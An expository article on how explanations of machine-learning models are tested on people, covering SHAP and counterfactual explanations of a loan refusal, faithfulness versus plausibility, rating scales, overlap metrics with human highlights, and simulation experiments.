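# Testing AI explanations on people, and why people accept shallow explanations

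## What an explanation of a model is, and the ways to test one

An explanation of a machine-learning model is an account, in words, numbers or a picture, of why the model produced a particular output or how it behaves in general. Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the field that tries to give people such explanations. People need them because current models calculate their outputs from thousands or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can learn from reading those numbers why one applicant got a loan and another did not. Researchers have produced many explanation methods but have tested them on people much less often, and the tests measure different things.

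### One refused loan, explained three ways

Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate each loan applicant's probability of default, and refuses anyone above 30%. The model's average estimate over all applicants is 20%. An applicant who earns £30,000 a year applies for a 48-month loan. The model estimates her probability of default at 35%, so the bank refuses her.

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the output. With invented numbers, her scores might be +13 points for loan length, +7 for income and −5 for credit history. Adding them to the average of 20 gives her own estimate, 20 + 13 + 7 − 5 = 35.

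Scores of this kind usually come from SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP adds the facts about the applicant one at a time and records how the expected prediction changes. Suppose the expected prediction is 20% given no facts, 30% given only the 48-month loan length, 24% given only the income, and 40% given both. If the loan length comes first, it adds 10 points and the income adds another 10. If the income comes first, it adds 4 points and the loan length adds 16. SHAP averages over the possible orders, so the loan length scores 13 and the income scores 7. Credit history, in this example, subtracts 5 points wherever it comes in the order. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of additive scores meets three conditions: the scores sum to the output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls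 when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey of these methods, stresses that the uniqueness proof leaves a choice open. To get a prediction "given only the income", somebody has to decide what to do about the other inputs. One can average over applicants with similar incomes, or over all applicants, which ignores that poorer people may ask for longer loans. The two choices can give different scores.

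The bank could instead send her a sentence: "We refused the loan mainly because you asked for 48 months to repay, which is long for your income; your credit history counted in your favour." Language models increasingly write such text. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) describes a setup in which a language model receives the applicant's data and the highest-ranking SHAP values and turns them into a short letter.

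Or the bank could offer a counterfactual, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. For example, the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been £45,000. The two incomes come from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which proposed this form of explanation for automated decisions. A counterfactual shows one change that would have been enough, but it doesn't show how the model weighs income against everything else. Other changes, perhaps a shorter loan, would normally have been enough too, so the paper recommends giving several counterfactuals.

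All of these explain a single output, and the field calls them local explanations. A regulator who suspects that the bank's model treats some group unfairly needs a global explanation, which describes the model's behaviour across all applicants. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggest that global explanations suit scientific understanding and detecting bias, while local ones suit someone who wants a specific decision justified.

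They are also all post hoc, meaning that somebody made them afterwards for a model that nobody can read directly. The bank could have avoided the problem by using a model simple enough to read, such as a table of points that a clerk adds up or a decision tree with a few branches. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) calls such models intrinsically interpretable. Lundberg and Lee write that the best explanation of such a model "is the model itself". A claim that a model is intrinsically interpretable still needs checking. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the example of attention, the part of a language model that sets how much weight each word gets. Some researchers had treated attention weights as a built-in explanation until others showed reasons to doubt that the weights reflect what drives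 the output.

### Faithful, plausible, or only one of them

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. Jacovi and Goldberg complain that researchers often conflate the two. They add that faithfulness comes in degrees, since any explanation simpler than the model must lose some information and will be inaccurate for some inputs.

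In the loan case, an explanation can easily sound plausible and still be false. "We refused the loan because of your credit history" would be an ordinary thing for a bank to write, but it is false here because credit history lowered the applicant's estimated risk.

Real data also produce the reverse case, an explanation that is right but sounds wrong. Van den Bulck and colleagues trained a model on German loan records from the 1970s and had five language models explain its refusals. According to the SHAP values, having no checking account, no savings on record, or a credit history labelled "critical" in the data could each count in an applicant's favour. A letter that reported this correctly would look like a mistake. OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini never got these three factors right, while the stronger gpt-4.1 and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-6 described them correctly in 80–94% of cases.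 Across all the datasets in the study, the usual mistake was to present something that had helped the applicant as a reason for the refusal. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) report an extreme instance from another credit model, where the generated text described three factors as raising the risk although the attributions scored them as lowering it. That was one audited case with a small language model, so it is evidence that such reversals happen, but not of how often.

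Both studies compare the text with the attribution, not with the credit model itself. If the attribution is wrong, a letter that repeats it exactly will also misdescribe the model.

An explanation can also be true and still leave the reader with a false belief. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, imagine an applicant of 32 with $4,000 in the bank, whose lender suggests raising the balance to $14,000. She plans to save for two years, assuming that a balance above $14,000 would serve just as well and that the advice will still hold when she is 34. The counterfactual guarantees neither, and both assumptions can fail if the model is complicated enough. Günther and colleagues worked out when such advice actually holds for a small decision tree trained on German credit data. The advice to put 100 DM into savings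 stayed valid only as long as the applicant did not open a checking account, a condition no applicant would guess.

The harm an unfaithful explanation does depends on how it is used. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because it has legal consequences and nothing about it looks wrong.

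### No answer key

For most real models, nobody has the true explanation, so we can't test a proposed explanation in the obvious way, by comparing the two. Mucsányi and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because anyone who already had the correct explanation could give it directly, without needing a method to generate one.

The lack of an answer key matters because explanation methods disagree. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) applied four attribution methods to a single prediction that a patient had diabetes. The patient's body mass index counted against the diagnosis according to SHAP, but in favour of it according to integrated gradients, another standard method.

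An answer key for testing whether explanations are faithful would list the features that influence the model's prediction. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish these from the features that are responsible for the outcome in the world. Suppose low income makes people default, but the bank's model has learned to predict default from postcode. A faithful explanation names the postcode, but someone who marks explanations by what ought to matter for a loan would mark it wrong.

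Artificial data are the exception, because researchers who build the inputs from known parts can remove one, run the model again, and take the change in output as that part's true importance. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues do this with simple images, tables and time series. This method works poorly on real applications, because researchers can't simply remove a person's income. They have to replace it with another value, which may produce an applicant unlike any in the training data.

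### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the available tests by how close they come to real use, and most later work keeps their terms.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations on the intended users as they do the real task. At the bank, loan officers would decide actual applications with the model's estimate and its explanation in front of them, and researchers would measure whether they catch more of the model's errors or discriminate less. Doshi-Velez and Kim want the results compared with how much explanations written by other people help with the same task, which is a demanding baseline. They regard success at this level as strong evidence because the evaluation tests what the system is for, though it is slow and expensive to run.

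Human-grounded evaluation keeps people but simplifies the task while preserving its essence, so that lay participants can stand in for loan officers. They list three examples:

- In a binary forced choice, a participant sees two explanations of the same refusal and picks the better one.
- In forward simulation, the participant sees the application and the explanation and predicts the model's output. The score is how often the prediction matches the model, whether or not the model was right about the applicant.
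- In counterfactual simulation, the participant also sees the output, and has to work out what to change in the application to turn the refusal into an approval.

Participants' answers in the two simulation tasks can turn out to be wrong, whereas the forced choice collects their opinions. This difference is easy to miss when all three are called "user studies".

Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. A researcher might count how many features the explanation mentions, on the theory that shorter is clearer, or delete the features with the highest scores and check whether the model's output changes. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought such tests were most appropriate for kinds of explanation that experiments with people had already validated. Many current tests aim to measure an explanation's faithfulness to the model's reasoning. Since nobody can observe that reasoning directly, each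 test relies on a proxy with its own assumptions, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the results can vary across tasks and models.

### Why bring people in

The simplest reason to test explanations on people is that explanations are meant for people. Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to present something in understandable terms "to a human", and a computed score cannot establish that anybody understood. The other reason is that where there is no known correct explanation to compare against, researchers can at least measure what people are able to do with the explanation they are given.

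Jacovi and Goldberg insist that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether the explanation matched the model would already understand the model. People judge plausibility instead. Mucsányi and colleagues describe the resulting confirmation bias, in which people accept an explanation because it names what a sensible person would have looked at. If it names something odd, the reader cannot tell from the explanation alone whether the method failed or exposed a fault in the model.

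An experiment in which an explanation helps people do a real task shows that the explanation is useful, but does not show that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

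Such experiments are uncommon. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had terms in the title or abstract that suggested human evaluation. The researchers read those and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested a method on people. The search would have missed studies that described their evaluation in other words, and an earlier survey they cite found a share of one in five among about 300 papers at leading conferences. The true share is probably well above 0.7% but still below half.

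### Three things called acceptance

When people do take part, researchers often report that participants "accepted" an explanation. This can mean at least three things. Participants may rate the explanation as clear, satisfying or trustworthy, they may feel that they understand the model, or they may follow the model's advice.

The refused applicant might rate the bank's letter as perfectly clear and still be unable to predict what the model would decide for a 36-month loan. A loan officer might find the same explanation useless but follow the model's advice anyway, because there are forty more files to get through. Following the advice is what the bank wants when the model is right, but it is overreliance when the model is wrong.

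In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) had people judge the fat content of meals with help from a simulated AI. The AI justified its advice either by listing ingredients or by showing similar meals. Participants preferred and trusted the lists, but they were better at noticing the AI's errors when they saw similar meals. Other participants, who only had to predict the AI's answer, preferred the similar meals, so ratings from one task did not predict ratings from the other.

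People's feeling that they understand is also only loosely connected to whether they do. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies and found that explanations raised people's reported understanding but had mixed effects on their tested understanding. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 participants predicted a simulated AI's decisions from highlighted charts. In an exploratory analysis, their ratings were associated with their accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct. With real models, nobody knows whether the highlights are fully correct.

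A study of one kind of acceptance is therefore not evidence about the others. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) used placebic explanations as its baseline, which are statements that look like reasons but tell the reader nothing new. It concludes that researchers should not rely on users' reports unless they also have an objective measure.

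## Asking people to rate explanations or comparing them with human ones

In the two tests that are easiest to run, researchers either ask people what they think of an explanation, or ask them to justify the answer themselves and then measure how closely the model's explanation agrees with theirs. Participants don't have to use the explanation for anything, so they can do either test in a few minutes without training.

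### Asking for an opinion

In a binary forced choice, participants pick the better of two explanations, and researchers count which method wins more often. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this a "basic face-validity test made quantitative", where face validity means appearing to do the job. The count only ranks the methods, so the winner may still be a poor explanation. Mohseni and Ragan (2018), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, expect people to pick whichever explanation best matches their own logic and background knowledge. If they are right, people would probably prefer a letter wrongly telling a loan applicant that her "critical" credit history had counted against her to one correctly saying that it had counted in her favour.

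Questionnaires collect more detailed ratings. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) introduced the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which researchers still use. They define satisfaction as the degree to which users "feel that they understand" the system, so the scale measures perceived understanding. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), participants rated their agreement with eight statements, including "Based on the explanations, I understand how the trained model works" and one that the explanations "contain sufficient details". The last two statements were that the explanations show how accurate the model is and that they let the participant judge when to trust it. Researchers could test these two claims, for instance by asking participants to estimate the model's accuracy, but the scale only records whether participants agree with them.

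Hoffman and colleagues did fairly modest work to validate the scale. They first asked 35 people at a meeting of XAI researchers whether each of nine candidate statements was essential for measuring satisfaction, useful, or unnecessary. They turned the answers into a score from −1 to +1, counting "useful" votes together with "essential" ones. The average was 0.60 among computer scientists and 0.43 among people with doctorates, against a recommended minimum of 0.50. One statement, that the explanation contained irrelevant details, confused many respondents, and the researchers dropped it. It was the only statement for which agreement counted against the explanation. With the remaining eight, a participant who agrees with everything out of politeness gives the explanation a perfect score.

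The scale had high internal consistency, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86. This statistic measures how strongly the answers to different items go together. Values near 1 suggest that the items measure a single thing, but don't show what that thing is. To check whether good explanations would score higher than bad ones, the researchers had eight volunteers from their own institute rate explanations of how cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes and how phones find directions. Good explanations averaged 42.75 points and bad ones 30.00, a large difference that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p < .08). The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some false statements. The result is some evidence for the scale, but it doesn't show how the volunteers would have rated a detailed, fluent explanation that was false.

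Other questionnaires had similar problems. According to the *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024), the ten-item System Causability Scale had been validated only in one small pilot study in medicine. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Evaluating the Objective and Subjective Impacts of xAI* (2022), a study with 286 participants, found no validated or generally accepted questionnaire for lay users. *Development of a Human-Centred Psychometric Test* (2023) did more of the usual checks and also compared people's answers with quantitative metrics. Such checks make a questionnaire a better measure of satisfaction, but *Beyond Satisfaction* cites a review warning that lay people's satisfaction may not represent an explanation's quality. This is a particular worry if the explanation is empty.

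### Scoring agreement with people

In the other test, people who have not seen any machine explanation see an input and its label, such as a film review and the word "positive", and mark the words that justify the label. Researchers then count how many of the marked words are also among those an attribution method scored highest. They can reuse the marks to test new explanation methods without recruiting more participants.

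Researchers often treat the words people mark as the correct explanation. In HateExplain, a dataset for detecting hate speech, annotators highlighted the text that justified their decisions. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) says these highlights "could serve as the ground-truth explanations". *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025) lists overlap with human marks as a common measure for language models.

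Let H be the set of words the person marked and E the set the explanation marked. Then |H ∩ E| is the number of words in both sets, and |H ∪ E| is the number in at least one. The usual scores are:

- Intersection over union (IoU) = |H ∩ E| / |H ∪ E|
- Precision = |H ∩ E| / |E|, the share of the explanation's words that the person also marked
- Recall = |H ∩ E| / |H|, the share of the person's words that the explanation found
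- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which equals 2|H ∩ E| / (|H| + |E|)

Suppose the person marks 10 words in the review, the explanation marks 8, and 6 words are in both sets. Together the sets cover 10 + 8 − 6 = 12 words, so IoU is 6/12 = 0.50. Precision is 6/8 = 0.75, recall is 6/10 = 0.60 and F1 is 12/18 = 0.67. Most researchers would call this decent agreement.

Now suppose the model barely used those words. Nearly all the reviews of one director's films in its training data were positive, so it learned to answer "positive" whenever the director's name appears. This is a spurious cue, a pattern that holds in the training data but has nothing to do with the question. A faithful explanation marks four words: the director's first name and surname, the film's one-word title, and "masterpiece". Of these, the person had marked only "masterpiece". IoU is now 1/13 = 0.08 and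 F1 is 2/14 = 0.14. The explanation that misdescribes the model scores more than six times as high on IoU as the faithful one.

This happens because the model does not appear in the formulas. H comes from the person and E from the explanation. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes the same objection to all scores that compare explanations with prior knowledge. Its example is an edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in a picture. Its output can look like a plausible explanation of an image classifier, although the program never uses the classifier.

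Comparing a saliency map with a person's outline takes an extra step, because the map gives every pixel a value, while the outline only separates the pixels inside it from those outside. Researchers usually choose a cut-off and count every pixel above it as marked. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) notes that automatic scores for saliency maps are meant to stand in for human evaluation but do not always agree with it.

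Rahnama (2023) warns in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* that the choice of measure can also decide which explanation scores better. Suppose people rate the importance of three features at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. One explanation gives 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25, which is close but has the top two in the wrong order. Another gives 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, which has the right order but gets the amounts badly wrong. The first explanation scores better on a distance measure, but the second scores better on rank correlation. Rahnama suggests comparing ranks for tabular data such as loan applications, because users usually see the features sorted by importance.

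### A benchmark of human marks

Mohseni and Ragan released a public benchmark of this kind in 2018. Ten people used a stylus to outline the area most important for recognising the object in each of 100 photographs. Two electrical engineers and two physicians highlighted words in newsgroup posts about electronics and medicine.

Mohseni and Ragan tested their benchmark on LIME, an attribution method that fits a simple model to a classifier's behaviour around a single input. LIME's explanations of a Google image classifier had a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.58. Mohseni and Ragan attributed the low precision to LIME highlighting irrelevant parts of the pictures, such as patches that did not belong to the cat. Those patches are irrelevant to a person looking for a cat, but LIME was right to highlight them if the classifier was using them, and we cannot tell from the benchmark whether it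 was.

Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, expanded the benchmark to 1,100 photographs and 400 texts, each marked by ten online workers. They combined the ten sets of marks so that a region counts for more if more people chose it. In pictures of animals, people tended to choose the face. The researchers then removed everything outside the object's outline to get rid of accidental marks. This would also remove marks people had made there on purpose, perhaps on the rails under a train, so any explanation that highlights the background loses points even if people had marked the same background.

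The researchers also used the benchmark to compare the two tests. They took 100 pictures of cats and dogs and made heatmaps with Grad-CAM, a standard method for showing which regions raised a classifier's score. They scored each heatmap by its mean absolute error, the average gap across all pixels between the heatmap and the human marks. If the marks give a pixel 0.8 and the heatmap gives it 0.5, the gap there is 0.3. Separately, 200 online workers rated "how good" the AI was at explaining the object in the picture, on a scale from 1 to 10.

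The ratings correlated with the benchmark scores at only 0.43, so agreement with the human marks accounted for about 18% of the variation in the ratings (0.43 squared). Agreement with a plain outline of the whole animal had a weaker correlation with the ratings, at 0.27. A researcher who collected only the ratings or only the benchmark scores would therefore learn rather little about the other, even though both are supposed to measure how good an explanation looks to people.

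Some of the gap came from the raters. Nobody rated any heatmap below 3, although several scored below 0.3 out of 1 on both sets of marks. Raters gave LIME's blocky heatmaps lower ratings than Grad-CAM's smooth ones, and the measured errors did not account for the difference. They also penalized heatmaps more for missing part of the animal than for spilling into the background. This last bias is the most worrying, because a spurious cue would show up as a highlighted background. The raters were online workers paid twenty cents a batch to judge heatmaps of cats and dogs, and Mohseni and colleagues caution that the ratings may not carry over to other tasks or users. They also say that their benchmark does not measure faithfulness and that they assume the explanations are faithful.

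Cats and dogs are also an easy case, because people agree about where the animal is. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019) warns that human marks do not work well for complicated tasks, where different groups of users may mark different things. A loan officer and an applicant could disagree about which facts justify a refusal, so an explanation's score would depend on which of them the researchers recruited.

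### Herman's argument

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, argues that the problem would gradually distort the whole field, not just individual tests. Herman distinguishes two strategies for making explanations. A descriptive strategy produces the most faithful explanation possible in a given form, such as a decision tree with fewer than ten levels. A persuasive strategy gives up some faithfulness to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or patience.

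The argument starts from studies in which people understood and trusted models better when the models matched their expectations. Where those expectations are wrong, people can rate an explanation more highly because it fits their mistake, even though it describes the model less accurately. This can happen without anyone intending it, because methods that score well get published and other researchers copy them. After some years, the standard methods have adapted to human biases without anyone knowing which features earned the high scores. Herman notes that fields like machine translation also rely on human judges but can tolerate this better because they aim to match what people do, whereas an explanation is supposed to tell people about something that may work quite differently from them.

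Herman's paper reports no experiment, but a later experiment fits its argument. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, had 40 people answer questions about short texts and justify their answers, either in writing or by highlighting the text. BERT, a small language model by current standards, answered the same questions, and two attribution methods highlighted the words that influenced its answers. The two methods agreed with people on only about 22% and 24% of the words that people had highlighted, even when the person and the model were both right or both wrong. The researchers then showed highlights to new participants and told all of them that the highlights came from an AI. These participants rated the human highlights as more helpful than the machine ones, even though the people who made the human highlights were explaining their own answers and knew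 nothing about how BERT worked.

But highlighting just the answer in the text did about as well as the full human highlights. Satisfaction scores did not differ significantly between any of the highlight types, though with groups as small as 15 people, the study could have missed a difference. Pafla and colleagues also found that more satisfied participants tended to be worse at judging whether the answers were correct.

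Some researchers now build human preferences into the explanation method. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (2023) describes a method trained to make its saliency maps as similar as possible to maps of where people looked. The researchers also examined faithfulness, which is essential because a high similarity score after such training only shows that the training worked.

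Herman proposes two remedies. The first is to make the explanation in two stages. A researcher might fit a decision tree with 40 levels, use a computed score to check how well it matches the model, and only then cut it to 10 levels so that people can read it. Anyone can then measure how much accuracy the cut cost. The second remedy is to write the user's expectations into the formula that the method optimises, as a penalty for departing from them:

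C × Σ (user's expected output − explanation's predicted output)²

C runs from 0 to 1 and represents how strongly users trust their own judgement over the explanation. The penalty still pulls the explanation towards what the user already believes, but the formula at least makes the size of the pull explicit. Herman admits that finding out what users expect takes a lot of resources, and that any bias left out of the formula will return. The two-stage version looks more practical.

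### Whether plausibility should count at all

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) goes further than Herman and argues against using plausibility as a criterion for explanations. An earlier version, *Rethinking AI Explainability and Plausibility* (2023), calls optimising and evaluating explanations for plausibility "sometimes harmful, and always ineffective". Jacovi and Goldberg's *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives a reason to agree. Someone who asks for an explanation wants to understand how the model reached its decision, not to be persuaded that the decision was correct, even when it was. A system that aims for plausibility therefore has a different goal from the user's, which Jacovi and Goldberg regard as an ethical problem.

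Others think an explanation must be plausible. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls plausibility "a necessary condition for all purposes of XAI". *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that an explanation has to be intelligible to be useful, and that people can only make sense of it if they find it plausible. This is partly right, since a loan officer who thinks an explanation is absurd may ignore it. But plausibility isn't necessary for every purpose. A developer looking for faults in the film-review model needs the explanation that names the director, which is useful because it is implausible.

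The psychology doesn't clearly favour either side. *Sensible AI* (2022) draws on the organisational theorist Karl Weick, who held that people making sense of a situation need a good story more than an accurate one. This supports the claim that people need plausible explanations, but it also suggests that they stop looking once they have one. *Sensible AI* gives the hypothetical example of a radiologist whose model relies on spurious correlations. The radiologist might not try to read the model's saliency map accurately because a plausible reading is already available.

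The claim "always ineffective" is also too strong. Rahnama's "blame problem" helps show when agreement with people is informative. If an explanation disagrees with people, either it misdescribes the model or the model works differently from people. The overlap score alone doesn't show which is the case, but a researcher who can rule out one cause can attribute the disagreement to the other.

Suppose we know that an image classifier recognises cats from the animal rather than the background, perhaps because we checked that it still predicts "cat" when we change the background and stops when we remove the animal. A saliency map that highlights the sofa is then probably wrong, and a low overlap score fairly counts against the explanation method. High accuracy alone would not show that the classifier relies on the animal because, as Rahnama points out, people and models can use different knowledge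 to do the same task.

If we instead have good reason to think the explanation is faithful, the same low score is evidence about the model. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) cites the objection that checking whether an explanation "looks reasonable" tests the model's accuracy and not the explanation's faithfulness. This objection matters little for a regulator auditing the bank's model, because the regulator wants to know whether the model uses reasonable grounds.

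Agreement also matters when the goal is usability, provided somebody has tested faithfulness separately. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for medical AI, recommends measuring the two independently. When a model estimates breast density from a mammogram, a radiologist needs the explanation to highlight the dense tissue. If a faithful saliency map highlights the edge of the film instead, the hospital should fix the model rather than the explanation method.

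## Asking people to predict what the model will do

An explanation can misdescribe the model even if it gets good ratings and a high overlap score. In a simulation test, participants predict what the model will do, and researchers compare those predictions with what it did. Someone who has learned something true about the model should predict its behavior better than someone who hasn't.

### How the test works

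In forward simulation as Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed it, participants can see the explanation while they predict the output. Most explanations make this too easy. The SHAP scores for the refused loan applicant add up to a 35% risk of default, so anyone who knows that the bank refuses applicants above 30% can add them up and predict the refusal. A letter that begins "We refused the loan" states the output directly. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, point out that an explanation consisting only of the model's output would get a perfect score, although it would teach people nothing about how the model works.

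Researchers therefore have to hide the model's output during the test and make sure that any explanation they show doesn't reveal it. They usually split the experiment into training and test trials. In training, participants see inputs with explanations and learn the model's output, often after predicting it themselves. In the test, they predict the output for new inputs and get no feedback. Some researchers also remove the explanations for the test, so that participants have to apply what they learned in training, while others leave them visible.

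*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) makes counterfactual simulation easier to score by giving participants an edited input instead of asking them to find a change that would flip the model's decision. Participants see the original input, the model's output and the edited input, and predict the model's output for the edited one. For example, a participant might learn that the bank refused a 48-month loan and predict what would happen if the same applicant asked for 36 months. In one round, participants also get an explanation of the original decision. The explanation describes the 48-month application, so it can't simply contain the answer for the 36-month one.

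People can often predict a model without any explanation, so the experiment also needs a no-explanation control. One of Hase and Bansal's models used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and it was right about 83% of the time. Someone who knew everybody's income but nothing about the model could match its output on about 83% of ordinary records by always giving the correct answer. Hase and Bansal chose their test records so that the model was wrong on half of them, which means this strategy would match its output only 50% of the time.

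Colin and colleagues added a second control, in which participants saw heatmaps computed from the photograph without using the classifier. A colourful image might make people pay more attention, and if the only control group saw no explanation, researchers would wrongly attribute that effect to the explanation method.

### How many correct answers beat guessing

Suppose the test has 20 trials and the model has two possible outputs. A participant who guesses has a one in two chance on each trial, so the probability of exactly k correct answers is

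C(20, k) / 2²⁰

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of 20. Adding this up from k = 15 to k = 20 gives 21,700 / 1,048,576, or about 2%. Starting from 14 instead gives about 6%. By the usual 5% standard, then, a participant needs 15 correct answers, or 75%, before guessing becomes an unlikely explanation. Even a 15 is weak evidence if we pick out the best scorer afterwards, since among 50 people who all guess, one will on average get that far.

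The average of 50 guessers varies much less than one guesser's score, with a standard deviation of about 0.016 instead of √(0.25/20), or about 0.11. Fifty guessers would therefore rarely average 54% or more, although 54% is less than one extra correct answer per person. The result can be statistically significant even if the typical participant has learned almost nothing.

### Heatmaps with known errors

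Baer and colleagues wanted to know how accurate an explanation has to be before it helps people predict a model. They used artificial data so that they could set the accuracy themselves. Each curve had 200 points and consisted of a random wiggle plus either a peak, if it belonged to Class A, or a valley, if it belonged to Class B. The added peak or valley took up 15% of the curve and could appear anywhere. The random wiggle had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so participants could not easily see which one determined the class. The researchers presented the true classes as an AI's decisions instead of using an actual AI, so they knew exactly why each curve got its class.

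A heatmap over each curve marked where the AI had supposedly looked. A fully correct heatmap covered the added peak or valley, with some noise to resemble the output of a real attribution method. The heatmap did not reveal the class, so participants still had to check whether the curve underneath went up or down. To make less correct heatmaps, the researchers slid the highlighted region sideways until it overlapped the true one by only 85%, 70% or 55%, without changing its general appearance. The 200 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree, and each saw heatmaps of only one level of correctness. They did 20 training trials with feedback, then 20 test trials without it.

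| Overlap with the true region | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

For each comparison between groups, Baer and colleagues tested whether accuracy was significantly lower when the heatmaps were less correct. They also tested whether they could rule out a drop of .10 or more, which is two extra mistakes in 20 trials. They needed the second test because failing to detect a drop doesn't show that there isn't one.

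Accuracy fell by .146 between the 100% and 70% groups, by .165 between the 100% and 55% groups, and by .081 between the 85% and 70% groups. All three drops were statistically significant. The researchers detected no drop between the 70% and 55% groups and could rule out one of .10 or more. The comparison between the 100% and 85% groups was inconclusive. The estimated drop was .066, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a drop of .148 to a gain of .017. Heatmaps that are 15% off might therefore lead people to get three fewer answers right out of 20, or might make no difference.

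Baer and colleagues suggest a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make little difference. The results may instead have levelled off because the 70% group was already close to chance. A further drop of .10 would have put the 55% group below chance, and confused people don't usually do worse than that. The experiment also had no group without heatmaps, so we can't tell whether a heatmap with 70% overlap is better than nothing, or worse because it draws attention to the wrong place.

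The averages also leave out large differences between participants. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test trials right, while many others scored near chance. Fewer people scored that high as the heatmaps got worse, and nobody in the 70% and 55% groups scored above 15. The spread of scores in the 55% group was .125, not much more than the .11 that guessing would produce.

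After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI was using. Only 14 of the 51 people with fully correct heatmaps named the peaks and valleys. Another 31 named something else, such as the overall trend of the curve, and 6 reported no pattern or described only the heatmap. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the heatmap, writing for instance that the AI "focused on the hot areas". Some of them had correct or nearly correct heatmaps showing which parts of the curve the AI used, but they did not work out what pattern it was using.

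Participants also rated statements about the explanations, such as whether they understood how the AI worked. In the fully correct group, the ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy, from .28 to .43. In the other groups, the correlations were mostly near zero, even at 85% overlap, where some participants still predicted very well. Even within the fully correct group, ratings correlated with accuracy only among people who scored 16 or more. These exploratory results come from small groups, but they suggest that ratings are least informative about people who have misunderstood. In the 55% group, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

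### Real models and real explanation methods

Earlier experiments used real models, which makes them more realistic but harder to interpret. Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates, some of them twice, on film reviews and census records. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples without explanations and predicted the model's output for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the output for those new inputs again. The counterfactual test also had a round without explanations, then one with them.

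Hase and Bansal compared five explanation methods with the no-explanation rounds, separately for each kind of data and each kind of test. Two of the 20 comparisons were statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy on the census records by 11 percentage points, and prototype explanations, which show the participant a similar known example, raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by almost 10 points. Luck alone would produce about one such result in 20 comparisons, and most margins of error were between 8 and 13 points either way. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for these two methods and can't show that the other three are useless.

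The fifth method, which combined the other four, got some of the highest ratings but improved predictions on the census records by only 0.3 points. More generally, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people who rated an explanation highly were more likely to use it to predict the model's output correctly.

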